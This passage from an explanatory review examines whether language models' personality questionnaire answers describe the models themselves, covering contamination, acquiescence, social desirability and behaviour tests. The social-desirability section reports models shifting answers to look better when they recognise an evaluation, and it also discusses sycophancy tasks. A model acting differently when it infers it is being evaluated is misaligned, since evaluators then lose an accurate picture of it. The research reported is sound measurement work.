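If the grouping of items came mainly from repeated words, rewording them would remove it. Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, tested this with a 38-item survey about industrial parks that covers nine constructs. They measured how clearly the constructs separate in the text:

contrast = (average similarity within constructs − average similarity between constructs) ÷ standard deviation of all similarities

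The original wording gave a contrast of 1.056. Feng and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each item 30 times, keeping the meaning but avoiding the survey's stock phrases. Averaged over the rewrites, the contrast was 0.884, or 83.7% of the original. Surface features such as shared words, shared letter sequences and length gave almost the same percentage on their own, 82.9%. The two percentages overlap because items about the same thing tend to use the same words, so they don't show whether meaning or surface features matter more.

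After paraphrasing, the contrast for individual constructs ranged from 23.9% to 135.1% of the original. In two large public surveys, the paraphrases separated the constructs more clearly than the original wording did. None of the three surveys is a Big Five inventory, and this part of the analysis used no answers from people. Still, rewording an inventory seems unlikely to remove much of what a respondent could infer from its meaning.

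### Which items go together and where a person stands

*Measuring the menu, not the food* gives the example of people in different towns rating the statements "It is raining" and "The lawn is wet". We can predict from the wording alone that people who agree with the first will mostly agree with the second, but not whether it is raining in any of the towns.

Similarly, item meaning can determine an inventory's structure (which items go together and in which direction) but not a respondent's level on the trait. In the toy formula from the previous section, the loading can come from the item's meaning, but the trait level has to come from somewhere else. *Measuring the menu, not the food* concedes that semantic predictions can't determine the level a person will start from. Once someone has answered the first four or five items of the leadership questionnaire, however, the next 40 answers become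 fairly predictable.

Members of the same research group ran a simulation with 153 people's answers to the leadership questionnaire. They deleted between 20% and 95% of the answers and had an algorithm fill the gaps using the remaining answers and how similar the items are in meaning. Even with 86% of the answers replaced, leaving about six real ones per person, the data closely resembled the original in total scores, Cronbach's alpha and factor structure. The same algorithm failed when it had no information about meaning. The few real answers showed how high or low each person tended to answer, and the algorithm used the similarities to extend that tendency to the other items.

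The structure of the answers can survive even when every description is wrong. Suppose 1,000 people fill in the BFI-44 honestly, and someone shuffles the completed forms and hands them back at random. Almost everyone now has a stranger's answers, but the correlations between items, alpha and the factors are unchanged, because calculating them doesn't involve the names on the forms. We could detect the shuffle only by comparing the answers with something outside the questionnaire, such as how much each person talks.

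A human-like factor structure in a language model's answers is weak evidence that the model is describing itself. Like high consistency, it fits both accounts, because the model may have learned how the items relate and applied that knowledge to whatever trait levels the prompts supplied. Models do not always reproduce the five-factor structure, and a failure would be more informative. If a model agreed equally with "is talkative" and "is quiet", it would be hard to treat its extraversion score as a description of anything.

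### People use both

People's ratings of themselves agree moderately with ratings by friends and relatives who know them well, and they predict behaviour to some extent. The correlation of 0.38 mentioned earlier, between people's questionnaire scores and their Facebook posts, would fall to about zero after the imaginary shuffle. So a person who answers "is talkative" uses the meaning of the word to understand the question and something about herself to choose the number. The success of semantic prediction is therefore not evidence against self-description in people, and it would be unfair to treat it as evidence against self-description in a language model.

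People's answers also contain links between items that the wording lacks. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptom items in Japanese, in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed a single factor in the answers but not in the text, plausibly because the two occur together in patients. Feng and colleagues add that the factors from people's answers were more strongly related to their diagnostic histories than the factors from the text were. Yanitski and Westbury also review a study that tested models of how the items in a character-strengths inventory group together, using both the items' wording and the answers of 31,697 people. About half of the models that did not fit the wording did fit the answers.

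When people's answers link poor sleep with physical illness, this suggests that they are reporting something that happened to them. The same link is weaker evidence of self-description in a language model, because the model could have learned from medical writing that the two often go together. Its answers would then reflect what it knows about patients and would not be evidence about its own conduct.

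## Have models memorised the inventories, and would that change their answers?

Few people who fill in the BFI-44 have read it before, but a language model may have seen the items, the scoring key and many papers about the results. The comparison with people leaves out this possible advantage. AI researchers use the term "contamination" for test material ending up in a model's training data.

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure memorisation of four questionnaires in 21 models: the BFI-44, the PVQ-40, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty) and the Short Dark Triad (manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy). They later revised the paper with a new measure of recall.

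### Five tests of what a model knows

Each model did five tasks with every item. The table illustrates them with "is reserved", item 6 of the BFI-44.

| Task | Example | Average, four inventories | Average, BFI-44 | GPT-5, BFI-44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the item | Write out item 6 of the BFI-44 | similarity 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Fill in the keyword | "I see myself as someone who is ___" | 39% correct | 34% | 84% |
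| Name the trait | Which of the Big Five does it measure? (extraversion) | F1 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Score the options | How many extraversion points does each answer earn? (from 5 for "disagree strongly" to 1 for "agree strongly") | error 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Hit a target score | Which answer earns 5 points for extraversion? ("disagree strongly") | error 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The errors are average distances, in points, from the correct or requested score. Han and colleagues conclude that popular inventories such as the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 show strong contamination. But only the first two tasks require models to supply the wording, and most models did poorly on those.

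### How much of the wording do models remember?

For comparison with the similarity of 0.31, Han and colleagues scored general definitions of the traits against the real items. The definitions reached 0.32, so when asked for a numbered item, the average model wrote something no closer to it than a description of the trait would have been. The comparison is fairly demanding, because the definition of extraversion contains words like "energetic", "enthusiastic" and "outgoing", which are close to the wording of actual items.

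A few models did much better than the average. GPT-5 reached a similarity of 0.56 across the four inventories and recovered 79% of the keywords. Han and colleagues also had another language model rate the reconstructions from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar). With refusals excluded, GPT-5 averaged 5.74 on the BFI-44 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.63, while 17 of the 21 models averaged about 2 or less. GPT-5 seems to have memorised nearly all of the BFI-44, but it averaged only 2.77 on the PVQ-40 and 2.12 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have memorised more.

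Reconstruction can also understate what a model remembers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 71% of the requests for BFI-44 items, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 98%. Han and colleagues attribute such refusals to copyright concerns. Their first version counted the character edits needed to turn each reply into the real item, which made Claude Sonnet 4.5 appear to have memorised the least of any model. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in only three of 96 attempts, but those three replies had a similarity of 0.95 to the real items. The task also depends on item numbers, so a model could know all 44 BFI statements and still lose marks for mixing up their order.

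The keyword task avoids the numbering problem but is still an imperfect test of memory. Without their keywords, "is talkative" and "is reserved" both become "I see myself as someone who is ___", so even a model that has memorised both items can't determine which word is missing. Other keywords are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. This may be why models recovered 57% of the keywords in the PVQ-40, whose items are short portraits of a person's goals, but only 34% in the BFI-44.

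Han and colleagues suggest that the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 show more contamination because they are better known. As evidence, they give citation counts of 12,560 for a paper on the Big Five inventory and 7,087 for one on the PVQ. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has only 4,226 citations, yet models recovered 35% of its keywords, at least as many as for the BFI-44. On the keyword task, at least, the amount of context in an item seems to matter more than the inventory's fame.

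### Knowing the key without having seen it

The models did far better at naming the trait, but that task doesn't isolate memory. Someone who has never heard of the BFI-44 can work out that "is reserved" concerns extraversion, especially with the five traits listed in the prompt, and that agreeing with it should lower the score. The scoring prompts also name the trait and tell the model to reverse the scale if the item requires it. These three tasks therefore measure whether models understand the items, which the trait-semantics account already assumes they do.

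Han and colleagues plausibly reason that a model that has memorised the wording and the scoring rules should be able to hit a target score, but a model that has memorised neither could do so too. Some models in the study come close to this second case. Qwen3-235B hit every target on the BFI-44 while recovering only 14% of the keywords. GPT-5 nano's error also rounded to zero, and it recovered 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 67% but missed its targets by 0.46 points on average. A calculation from the published figures for all 21 models gives a correlation of only about −0.33 between keyword recovery and target error on the BFI-44.

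For comparison, choosing among five options at random would miss by 1.73 points on average. The models with almost no error were mostly from the GPT-5, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 families, which can reason at length before they answer. That ability may help more on this task than having read the inventory.

Some of the scoring errors also look like mistakes in following the procedure. If a model scored every BFI-44 item in the same direction, it would be wrong by an average of 2.4 points on the 16 reverse-keyed items and correct on the other 28, so its overall error would be 2.4 × 16/44 = 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's error was also 0.87. Llama 3.1 405B had an error of 2.25, close to the 2.4 it would get by scoring every item backwards. But its error on the target-score task was only 0.53, so it can't have been that confused about how the items are keyed. It may have listed the scores in the wrong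 order.

Items whose scoring key differs from the obvious reading would make a better memory test. The trait definitions that Han and colleagues used list "shy" under neuroticism, whereas the BFI-44 counts its item about shyness towards extraversion. Five models placed every BFI-44 item, including this one, under the official trait in all three runs. This is still weak evidence of memory, since many people think of shyness as the opposite of being outgoing.

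Song and colleagues suspect that models score consistently because they recognise which items belong together. A model could also do this without having seen the items before. Rewriting the items to make the trait harder to spot would test that recognition more directly.

### What could a model remember?

Besides an item's wording and scoring key, a model could remember how people typically answer it and what researchers have published about earlier models. The effect of these memories on its answers would depend on whether they supply the item's loading or the persona's level in the earlier toy formula.

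Remembering an item's wording doesn't favour a rating of 2 or 4. But it might help the model identify the questions as a personality test, and the model might then answer differently from how it would in conversation.

The scoring key gives the sign of each item's loading, which a model that understands the words can already work out. Remembering the key would make answering from the items' meaning easier and perhaps more reliable, and it could correct the answer to an ambiguous item. But the key contains no information about how extraverted the model's persona is.

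A model that has memorised typical human answers could give those instead of calculating its own. Suppose it has read that people average 3.3 on the talkative item, and it gives the nearest whole number. It will answer 3 whether its persona is chatty or withdrawn and whether its own replies are long or short, so neither the trait-semantics formula nor the self-description formula would describe what it is doing.

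The persona's trait levels could come from published profiles of earlier models. Papers have described chatbots as agreeable and low in neuroticism, and a new model might answer as if these descriptions applied to it. Han and colleagues mention this worry, citing earlier work on GPT-3. This would be a special case of the trait-semantics account, with the persona taken partly from the research literature. The answers might be accurate if the new model behaves like the old ones, but they wouldn't change if its behaviour changed.

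So memories of typical human answers and published profiles are the most likely to change a model's answers, but none of the five tasks tests for either. A model could recite the whole BFI-44 without knowing how anyone answered it, and a model that recalls none of the items could still have picked up the idea that chatbots are agreeable.

In the persona experiments of Serapio-García and colleagues, scores followed the prompt, so a fixed average of human answers can't fully explain them. Typical human answers could still influence a model with no assigned persona, or one that doesn't know what its persona implies for a particular item.

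### Remembering an item and using the memory

Showing that a model has memorised an inventory doesn't show that it uses the memory when it answers. A psychologist who has taught the BFI-44 for twenty years knows its items and its key, but she can still answer it honestly about herself. We would need to know whether the model would have answered differently without the memory. Han and colleagues did not test this and leave the effect of contamination on the results to future work.

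*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) comes closer, because it compares recall with the answers models gave. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, including age, education and role, and asked the models to answer 68 survey items as those employees. The items were in Lithuanian and covered work performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. The researchers then scored how closely the answers resembled human ones, using measures such as the spread of answers and the correlations between items.

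Models might have scored highly because they had seen the Lithuanian questionnaires in training. To check, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked each model for an item by its number, and separately showed it one item and asked for the next. They counted a reply as high recall if its edit distance from the published Lithuanian wording was at most 0.30, where 0 is a perfect match. The best model reached that threshold 4.7% of the time, and 22 of the 37 never did. Recall was almost unrelated to how human-like a model's answers were (rank correlation −0.04).

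Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that word-for-word memory of the Lithuanian items doesn't explain the human-like answers. The low recall rates support this, since the models had hardly any memorised wording to use. The correlation adds little, because recall ranged only from 0 to 4.7%, which is almost too narrow to reveal a relationship. Many models said they didn't know the items, but given the Claude refusals in the other study, we should be careful about treating a failure to recite as proof of ignorance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also used work surveys and assigned personas, so their results don't show whether a model remembers the BFI-44 when it answers as itself.

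Some of the models' knowledge may also have come from English. GLM-5.1 could not produce the Lithuanian wording of the work-performance questionnaire, but while trying, it wrote statements that matched the original English version. The probe did not measure recall of the English items, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge that models may have applied what they learned from English papers. A study could avoid this problem by using surveys written specially for it.

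Changing the language made only a moderate difference to the answers. For 30 of the profiles, a model answered the questionnaire in both Lithuanian and English, and its average answers to the same items correlated at 0.89 between the two languages. They differed by 0.26 points on average, compared with 0.05 between repeated runs in one language. Most of the pattern therefore doesn't depend on the items' exact wording. Item meaning would explain this, but a model that had memorised facts about the English items could also apply them to a translation.

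Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė put the item "I don't like changes" to 31 models, 20 times for each of 30 employees. Each employee's profile included a rating of how personally relevant recent changes at work were to them. The less relevant the changes, the more strongly the models agreed with the item, with an average correlation of −0.72. Among the 263 employees in the full human sample, the correlation was only −0.14.

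A model repeating a remembered average should give the same answer for every profile. Most of these models seem to have inferred that someone unaffected by change must dislike it, and they applied that inference much more strongly than the human data support. They appear to have answered from the item's meaning and the persona, which is evidence against simple recall.

GPT-5.4 mini, by contrast, answered 2 in 552 of its 560 attempts, whichever profile it was given. Its answers averaged 1.99, and the 30 employees' answers averaged 2.07. A model that had memorised the typical human answer would give similar answers, but so would one that ignored the profile and answered as a generic, reasonably adaptable employee.

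## Do models respond to the trait or to how good the answer sounds?

Both versions of the toy formula assume that the answer depends on a trait level, either the persona's or the behaviour's. But a model might instead tend to agree with any statement, pick whichever answer sounds better, or reject anything that implies feelings or a body. The table shows how each habit alone would affect the answers to three BFI-44 items.

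| What decides the answer | "is outgoing" | "is quiet" | "worries a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tendency to agree | agree | agree | agree |
| How good the answer sounds | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Reluctance to claim feelings | no effect | no effect | disagree |
| A sociable, calm persona | agree | disagree | disagree |

The item "is quiet" can reveal a tendency to agree, because a model with that tendency would agree with it too. A preference for good-sounding answers is much harder to rule out, because it produces the same answers as a sociable, calm persona.

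### Agreeing with opposites

Early chatbots did badly on reverse-keyed items. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave 50 short Big Five statements to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken the same test online. After reverse-scoring, they subtracted the average score on reverse-keyed items from the average on forward-keyed items, the ones on which agreement raises the trait score. The difference is about 0 for someone who answers by content, as it was for the average person, and 5 − 1 = 4 for someone who marks 5 for everything.

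GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5 for indiscriminate agreement. The models often affirmed both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". The toy formula can't produce this at any persona level, because opposite loadings put the two answers on opposite sides of 3. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is higher than 89% of people, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, the models answered as a range of assigned personas, and none of the three reproduced the five separate traits that psychologists find in people.

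Newer models do better, at least when they answer as an assigned persona. In August 2026 Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked the 31 models that had answered repeatedly as Lithuanian employees. In all 31, answers to forward-keyed items correlated negatively with answers to reverse-keyed ones, as they should. Across all 37 models in the study, the tendency to agree was on average only 0.24 human standard deviations stronger than in people. The difference ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed less readily than people do, to 1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. However, the items were about change at work, not personality.

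The results are very different when models aren't given a persona. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 instruction-tuned models the 300 IPIP-NEO items, each in a fresh conversation. They tested whether models that agreed more with forward-keyed items agreed less with reverse-keyed ones. Depending on the trait, the correlation between the two averages was −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people, but +0.61 to +0.81 among the models.

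Meyer and colleagues interpret this with a formula much like the earlier ones. Leaving out random error, on a five-point scale it is

answer = 3 + k × (trait − 3) + lean

where k is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and the lean is a respondent's preference for one end of the scale regardless of content. A higher trait level moves the two kinds of answer in opposite directions, while a higher lean raises both. If trait and lean vary independently, the covariance between the two averages is the variance of the lean minus the variance of the trait, so a positive correlation means that models differ more in lean than in trait. By their estimate, the lean accounts for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Some models lean towards disagreement, so an assistant's habit of agreeing with its user can't be the whole cause.

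This result describes differences between models, so it doesn't show that each model ignores what the items mean. Suppose one model has an extraversion of 3.9 and a lean of −0.3, and another has 4.0 and +0.3. The first averages 3.6 on forward-keyed items and 1.8 on reverse-keyed ones, and the second averages 4.3 and 2.3. The second is higher on both, so the correlation across the two models is positive, even though both described an extravert. Models that share a persona and differ mainly in how they use the scale would produce this pattern. The prompts in the Lithuanian study described 30 different employees, so there was more variation in the trait for the answers to reflect.

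However, the rest of the data doesn't fit a strong shared persona very well. Most of the 56 models scored near the midpoint on all five traits, though a good assistant should score well above it on agreeableness. The panel included many small models, some with only a billion parameters, and five models gave the same number to all 300 items. The correlations were still positive without those five, from 0.55 to 0.74. The ten proprietary models had smaller leans than the open ones. Their leans matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but were about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. A habit of using one end of the scale is therefore often the best explanation of the weakest models' scores, while in the strongest models it looks more like a distortion added to something else.

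The lean also affects how to read the earlier consistency figures, because on a scale with only forward-keyed items it pushes every answer the same way and raises Cronbach's alpha just as a trait would. Meyer and colleagues found across 29 scales and tasks that a scale's apparent reliability in models depended almost entirely on how many of its items had the trait and the lean pushing toward opposite answers. The IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced, so a tendency to agree can't by itself explain the very high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found for Flan-PaLM. It might explain the negative alphas they found for PaLM without instruction tuning, since on a balanced scale a varying lean moves the reverse-scored answers in the opposite direction from the others.

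### Choosing the answer that sounds better

Balancing forward- and reverse-keyed items doesn't control for social desirability. Agreeing with "is outgoing" raises the extraversion score and sounds good, while agreeing with "is shy" lowers it and sounds worse. A model that picked the more flattering end of the scale would agree with the first and disagree with the second, as an extravert would. Across the whole inventory, it would score high on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Its answers to reverse-keyed items would be consistent with its answers to forward-keyed ones, and its profile would be close to the one researchers usually report for chatbots.

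To separate the two, researchers have to change something that affects how much a model favours good-sounding answers but leaves the trait alone. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of questions in the prompt. Aadesh Salecha says in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked* that the researchers asked the questions one at a time, 20 at a time or all 100 at once, and wiped the model's memory between batches. With 20 questions in the prompt, the answers moved towards the desirable end of every trait.

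The same thing happened with models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 families, and the larger and more recent models moved further. The researchers included reverse-keyed items such as "I don't talk a lot" to check whether a growing tendency to agree was responsible. They suggest that models can recognise a long run of such questions as a personality test. In PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, they say that models behave differently when they infer that someone is evaluating them. Salecha says in *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable* that the likely cause is the last stage of training, in which people choose the replies they prefer.

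These models date from 2024 and earlier, and the finding may not hold in the same form today. The shift is hard to explain by self-description, because a model's habit of writing at length doesn't change when 19 more questions are added to the first. A persona with one fixed level of extraversion doesn't explain it either. The trait-semantics account can explain it more easily if a recognisable test brings out a slightly different character, someone who knows that this is a test and wants to do well. That character would still need to know what each item means to tell which answer is flattering.

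The model may really be more sociable and more careful while under evaluation, since conduct can also depend on context. Both sets of answers would then be true self-descriptions. A test of this would put a conversational task in the same prompt as the 20 questions and check whether the replies changed along with the ratings.

### Pairs of equally flattering statements

Psychologists who worry about job applicants faking a personality test often replace ratings with choices between two statements that sound equally good. The applicant says which is more accurate, and an applicant who wants to impress has no reason to prefer either. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji built a test of this kind for language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (February 2026).

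They started from 98 Big Five statements and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each characteristic is in an adult, from 1 to 9. They compared these ratings with published human norms. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits. It first minimised the largest gap in desirability within any pair, then reduced the overall mismatch. The largest gap was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. A pair might set a statement about being prepared against one about putting people at ease. The respondent answers on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate).

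Nine models took the test as each of 50 invented people whose Big Five levels the researchers had set in advance. Each model answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. It also rated the same 60 statements singly, on an ordinary seven-point scale. The measure of faking for each trait was

shift = average change in score from honest to impressive ÷ standard deviation of that change across the 50 people

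with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive shift always means a more desirable score. The shifts were consistently large when models rated statements singly and much smaller with the matched pairs. The scores from the pairs still largely recovered the levels that the researchers had assigned, although the balance between less faking and good recovery varied from model to model.

The shift on this measure can be large even when scores change little, because it is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. That standard deviation is small when every invented person moves by nearly the same amount. An average change of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a shift of 2, while an average change of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0 gives a shift of only 1. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, who used the same kind of statistic to study swapped demographic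 details, warn that uniform reactions inflate it.

The large shifts show that models can identify flattering answers and give them on request. Because the models were instructed to fake, the shifts don't show whether they also do so unasked. Matching reduced the shifts, as expected, since the researchers chose the pairs to have that effect. The recovery of the assigned profiles is more informative, because a model that went only by how good a statement sounds would have no basis for choosing between two that sound equally good, and its scores would contain no information about the person it was playing. Most of that information survived, so the models must have been using the content of the statements as well.

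That is evidence that models answer from what the items mean, and not only from how good an answer sounds. Some of the recovery may come from matching words, because the descriptions of the invented people used trait adjectives from the list that Serapio-García and colleagues compiled. "Honest" here meant faithful to an invented person, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a model can describe itself.

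### One profile for 244 models

If models answer from a persona, and developers all train much the same assistant, the models' profiles should look alike. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families. They first checked whether the items of five Big Five inventories were suitable for describing a language model. The original human items did not meet an acceptable standard, but items adapted for language models could. The researchers then gave the best of the five inventories to every model.

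Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, so knowing which model produced a score helps very little in predicting it. This may be compatible with the earlier finding that different models return recognisably different profiles, since small differences can still be consistent.

Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so a model that scored higher on any of the four almost always scored higher on the other three. People, by contrast, can easily be diligent without being sociable. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuning moved scores towards the socially desirable end.

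In terms of the toy formula, these models seem to have something like a single level for four traits, which could be called how admirable the character is. This fits the trait-semantics account well. Developers want an assistant that is curious, diligent, friendly and kind, so a model that answers for such a character will score high on all four traits, and one that has learned the character less thoroughly will score lower on them all.

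It fits the approval explanation equally well, and here the two explanations are hard to separate even in principle. Post-training creates a persona that people approved of, so "What would this character say?" and "What would sound good?" have the same answer for most items in a Big Five inventory. We could separate the explanations only on items where a good assistant differs from an admired human. Physical courage might be one such case, since people admire it and an assistant has no occasion to show it.

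The models may still be describing themselves. Instruction tuning changes how a model behaves as well as what character it plays, so a tuned model that rates itself as more cooperative than its base version may be right. The correlations of 0.92 are harder to explain this way, because a model can become more careful without becoming chattier by the same amount. If the scores reflected how models behave, we'd expect at least some models to score high on one trait and low on another.

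The tendency to agree could also have contributed to the collapse. When traits are measured with more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items, models that agree more score higher on all of them, and this alone makes the traits correlate. Meyer and colleagues found that this tendency was the main difference between models, so desirability may not explain the whole collapse.

### Statements about an inner life

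Many questionnaire items ask about things that a chatbot might deny having, such as worries, daydreams or a racing heart. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, empathy, inner speech and well-being. The standard prompt presented one item with its scale and didn't specify who was answering. A second version told the model to answer as a typical human, not as an AI.

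They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, using weights drawn from the models' own answers rather than the official scoring key. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next accounted for 12.0%. With 45 unrelated scores from 50 models, the largest component would account for roughly 8% by chance. Of the 45 questionnaire scores, 32 correlated with the first component at more than 0.5 in either direction, including those for empathy (0.95), mindfulness (0.94) and general personality (0.93).

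The analysis first standardises the scores, which removes whatever all the models have in common. It can therefore find one dominant difference between models even if they are mostly alike, as they were in Zierahn and colleagues' study.

To find out what the component was, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology interns rate 300 of the items without knowing the hypothesis or seeing any answers. The interns judged, among other things, how much each statement attributes an inner life to the respondent and how socially desirable it is. For the 289 items with usable data, the researchers compared these ratings with how strongly each item correlated with the component. With the other ratings held constant, items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (standardised effect 0.23) and desirable items negatively (−0.41). The other four ratings had no clear independent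 effect.

Models at one end of the component agree with more statements about inner experience and more unflattering statements, while models at the other end present themselves as admirable and as having little inner life. Command R7B, a small model from 2024, scored furthest towards inner experience, at 8.05, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored furthest the other way, at −10.34. Models from the same company sometimes had very different scores. The standard GPT-5.4 was slightly on the inner-experience side, at 1.42, far from the Pro version. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models also fell on opposite sides, with Flash at 5.52 and Pro at −7.54. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that post-training produces the pattern by making models agreeable while discouraging them from presenting themselves as human, but they point out that the gaps within companies make a deliberate policy less likely.

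The six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation between items, so much about the component remains unexplained. Some of the strongest items don't fit the description. An item about friendship at work correlated positively with the component and one about loneliness correlated negatively, although friendship is more desirable. A tendency to agree doesn't explain the component either, since it should make nearly all items correlate in the same direction.

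For each item, Plisiecki and colleagues divided the variance between models under the standard prompt, which didn't say who was answering, by the variance when models were told to answer as a typical human. Items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy had some of the highest ratios, along with some about persistence and appearance, meaning that models agreed much more on these items under the human prompt. The researchers then scored each model on the items with ratios above one, using its answers to the standard prompt. That score correlated with the component at 0.86, though the two would have been related to some extent anyway because they come from the same answers.

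A model that rejects "I feel dizzy" for itself but accepts it for a typical human is taking account of what it is. This is a kind of self-reference, and neither acquiescence nor a remembered average of human answers would produce it. But the model needs no information about its own conduct to answer this way. It could learn from text that language models have no inner ear, and could apply that fact just as well to another company's chatbot. As with Lindsey's example of the model that calls itself a transformer, the answer can be true without the model having examined itself. Plisiecki and colleagues also stress that accepting or rejecting such statements doesn't show whether a model has experiences.

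Some models may also have landed at the inner-experience end because the standard prompt didn't specify who the respondent was, and they filled in the questionnaire as an ordinary person would, without meaning anything about themselves. The component would then partly measure whom a model takes the "I" in the item to be. Two models with the same assistant character could get different scores on dozens of questionnaires because one answered as that character and the other as a member of the public. The standard prompt also produced more missing or unusable replies than the human prompt (7.1% against 3.1%), and some of these were presumably refusals to answer as anyone.

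Neuroticism is the Big Five trait most susceptible to these effects, because its items mostly describe unpleasant feelings. A model might reject them because it tends to choose answers that sound good, because it avoids claiming to have feelings, or because it has a calm persona. Any of these could produce the low neuroticism scores that researchers keep finding in chatbots, even if the model uses no information about how it behaves when a conversation becomes difficult.

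## Do the answers match what the model does?

Chatbots' low neuroticism scores have several explanations that don't involve behavior, so it makes sense to examine behavior directly. If the self-description account is right, models that write longer answers should score higher on items about being talkative, and models that give in to users more often should score higher on items about giving in. This is the most direct test of the account because researchers can run it without knowing what happens inside the network.

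Even if a model's answers match its behavior, it may not be describing itself, since the persona may just resemble that behavior. A mismatch doesn't prove the trait-semantics account either, because a model might try to describe itself and get it wrong, as people do when they overrate how well they listen.

### Mistaken, or not describing itself at all

A model is describing itself only if its answers would change with its behaviour. Its self-description can still be mistaken, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy still measures weight. If its answers would stay the same however it behaved, the model isn't describing itself, even when the answers are true. They are like a number painted on a scale's dial that happens to match the weight of the person standing on it.

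Comparing many models helps to tell these apart. If every model overrates its patience by one point, the models still come out in the right order and their answers correlate perfectly with behaviour. Only errors that differ between models lower the correlation. If those errors are unrelated to behaviour, and their standard deviation is s times that of the real differences between models, then

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + s²)

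If models' errors in describing themselves are as large as the real differences between models, their answers still correlate at 0.71 with their behavior. The correlation falls to 0.32 if the errors are three times as large. Mistaken self-description can therefore easily explain a moderate correlation, but it can explain one near zero only if the models make large errors that differ from one model to the next.

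### Big Five scores and laboratory tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion* (a different team from the one that measured contamination), gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-control. They then tested the models' behaviour with four tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned rewards and bad ones brought penalties.
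- In a word-association task, it matched names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad", which gave a measure of stereotyping.
- It answered factual questions, half of them involving invented things, and stated its confidence twice. The researchers checked the first statement against its accuracy and the two statements against each other.
- It judged moral dilemmas that have no correct answer, then saw each one again with a user's opposing opinion. Switching sides counted as sycophancy.

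The predictions came from research on people, which has found, for example, that extraverts tend to take more risks and agreeable people give way more readily. In the models, about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, but only 52% of those went in the predicted direction, when chance would give 50%. Larger models did somewhat better. Across all associations, significant or not, Qwen3-235B matched the human direction 82% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, though only the Qwen figure was reliably above chance.

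These results show that one can't use a model's Big Five scores to forecast its behaviour as one might with a person's. They are weaker evidence that the answers are unrelated to behaviour. A model could accurately call itself kind and still keep its position on a moral dilemma, because kindness doesn't require changing sides. Even an association in the unexpected direction means that answers and behaviour are related. Each model's 27 runs also differed only in the system prompt, the temperature and chance, so its behaviour may have varied too little between runs to reveal a relationship with its answers.

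Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable or self-controlled, and tested whether they could predict from questionnaire scores or behaviour that a persona was present. In one comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by about 50, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Sycophancy was reliably linked to the persona with at least one wording of it, but the link was far weaker than for self-reported agreeableness. Similarly, the self-control persona raised self-control scores without reliably changing play in the card game.

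This is close to the reverse experiment described at the start, in which the description of the persona changes but the behaviour does not. The answers followed the description, as the trait-semantics account predicts. But the models had been told to play a part, and the tasks may have given them little chance to act it out. Serapio-García and colleagues found that personas showed in invented Facebook posts, whereas Song and colleagues found that they did not shift the probabilities of ready-made replies in the pattern seen in humans.

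### Questions written for chatbots

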